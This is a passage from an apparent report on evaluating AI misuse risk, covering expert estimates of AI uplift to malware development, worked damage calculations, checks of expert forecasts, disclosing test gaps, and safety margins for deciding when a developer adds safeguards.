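| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

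The average answer for the hardest puzzle was 58%, but no expert gave a figure between 38% and 70%. Group A thought a model this capable would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought real malware development was messier than isolated puzzles, and that few criminals would know how to use the model well. The experts therefore disagreed about whether tested tasks predict untested ones, which was the problem that had made their estimates necessary.

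Discussion within each group may also have brought its members' answers closer together. Before the first discussion, these five experts' answers ranged only from 25% to 35%, and the two groups' answers diverged during the session. Five people are too few to tell whether harder puzzles exposed a real disagreement or discussion led each group to a shared view.

### From an estimate to a risk

A hypothetical example shows how much the disagreement matters. Suppose 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, 10% of attempts gain access, 40% of break-ins with working malware lead to theft, and each theft costs $20 million. If the malware works in 25% of break-ins, the baseline rate, the expected damage is $40 million a year. At 38% it is about $61 million, and at 75% it is $120 million.

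This calculation changes only one part of the model. AI might also help criminals write better emails or encourage more groups to attempt attacks. Experts seem even less sure about quantities such as the number of attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that estimates of such quantities varied much more than estimates of probabilities. Agreement scores between the experts ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

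Expert estimates are cheap compared with a laboratory trial. Murray and colleagues ran a two-hour workshop and paid each participant $200. Expert estimates can also cover areas that have no tests. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk could be over five years. Such broad estimates may help a government set priorities, but a developer can't use them to decide whether its next model needs stronger safeguards.

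Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that few people know both the relevant field and AI development well enough to serve as experts. Some researchers therefore use AI models instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes prompting a model once for each of several expert profiles and averaging the results. The researchers checked, among other things, whether the estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark and followed the same trends as human answers. These are sensible checks for consistency, but a model could pass them all and still give wrong estimates for real attacks.

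### Checking the experts

Murray and colleagues did not compare their estimates with real events. This would be hard to do because, although victims may notice a successful attack, nobody counts the malware projects that criminals abandon.

Researchers can partly check predictions by collecting them before an experiment and comparing them with the results. Before the Active Site laboratory trial, for example, forecasters expected AI to help novices far more than it did.

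In the CRUX research case, 12 collaborators made predictions before seeing any results. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about technical problems expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents resolved every obstacle except a bug in the scaffold. The collaborators were more accurate about the quality of the research, giving a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

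Experts overestimated how much AI would help in one experiment and underestimated agents' engineering ability in another, so an evaluator can't correct their estimates by always adjusting them in the same direction. More forecasts checked against experimental results would show which experts to trust on which questions. Until then, an expert estimate is much stronger evidence of what informed people believe, and why, than of how large a risk is.

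### Publishing what a test leaves out

An evaluator who can't test something can at least say so next to the score. A useful note would include the missing task, the reason it is missing, whether it is part of a pathway to serious harm, and whether including it would probably raise or lower the score. For a written biology test, the evaluator might write, "We did not test laboratory work. Novices may do much worse in practice than these scores suggest."

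Outsiders can check such statements too. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) presents BenchRisk, a system in which outside assessors score benchmarks on problems that could mislead users, including poor coverage. Scoring starts from the worst case, and a benchmark's builders can improve its score by showing what they did about each problem. This gives them a reason to document weaknesses they might otherwise leave out.

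Publishing every gap in testing could help someone misuse a model, since it might show where the developer's defences are untested. For the most dangerous abilities, the developer could give the details to a regulator and publish only a general description, but should still disclose that the test was partial.

### Reporting a range and adding a margin

If evaluators report only a single number, readers can't see what was left unmeasured. In the earlier five-step pathway, the chance of completing all the steps was between 0.7% and 59%, depending on the untested step. If experts put that step's chance of success between 5% and 30%, the range would narrow to 3.3–19.7%. The developer should publish both ranges, because the first comes from the test results and the second also depends on the experts being right.

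If the developer's limit is 5%, it can't tell even from the narrower range whether the model is below that limit, so a cautious developer would assume that it isn't. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, describes the company taking this kind of precaution by planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk.

A margin can also allow for progress between tests. Suppose a test might understate the risk by a factor of two, and the risk might triple before the next test. A developer that wants to stay below 5% should then add safeguards once the measured risk reaches

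5% / (2 × 3) = 0.83%

The two factors are estimates, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to choose small values. Publishing them would let outsiders challenge them. The margin should be larger when harm is irreversible, or when the developer plans to release the model's weights.

A developer can limit the burden of extra safeguards on legitimate users by saying in advance what test result would lead it to relax the safeguards. Otherwise, a temporary precaution could last for years because nobody has a reason to run the missing test.

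### Choosing a method for each gap

The methods work best together, with cheap tests run on every model and slower studies used to check those tests. The table also includes methods from earlier sections: simulated users, surrogate outcomes, uplift studies and persuasion trials.

| Omitted area | Cheap test for every model | Stronger evidence, collected less often | When direct testing is impossible or too late |
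|---|---|---|---|
| Several parties | Simulated users and scripted partners | Open-world evaluations with real customers, reviewers or other companies' agents | Staged release, and incident reports that cover groups of agents |
| Slow results | Simulated businesses, and surrogate outcomes checked against final results | Long trials that compare people who get access early with people who get it later | Monitoring for gradual changes, and expert estimates given as a range |
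| Physical action | Written tests and simulated robots | Uplift studies in laboratories, and trials with real robots | Expert estimates for steps too dangerous to test, with a safety margin |
| Influence on real people | Conversations with simulated targets | Persuasion trials with volunteers, including later follow-ups | Monitoring for influence campaigns, and expert estimates for high-stakes decisions |
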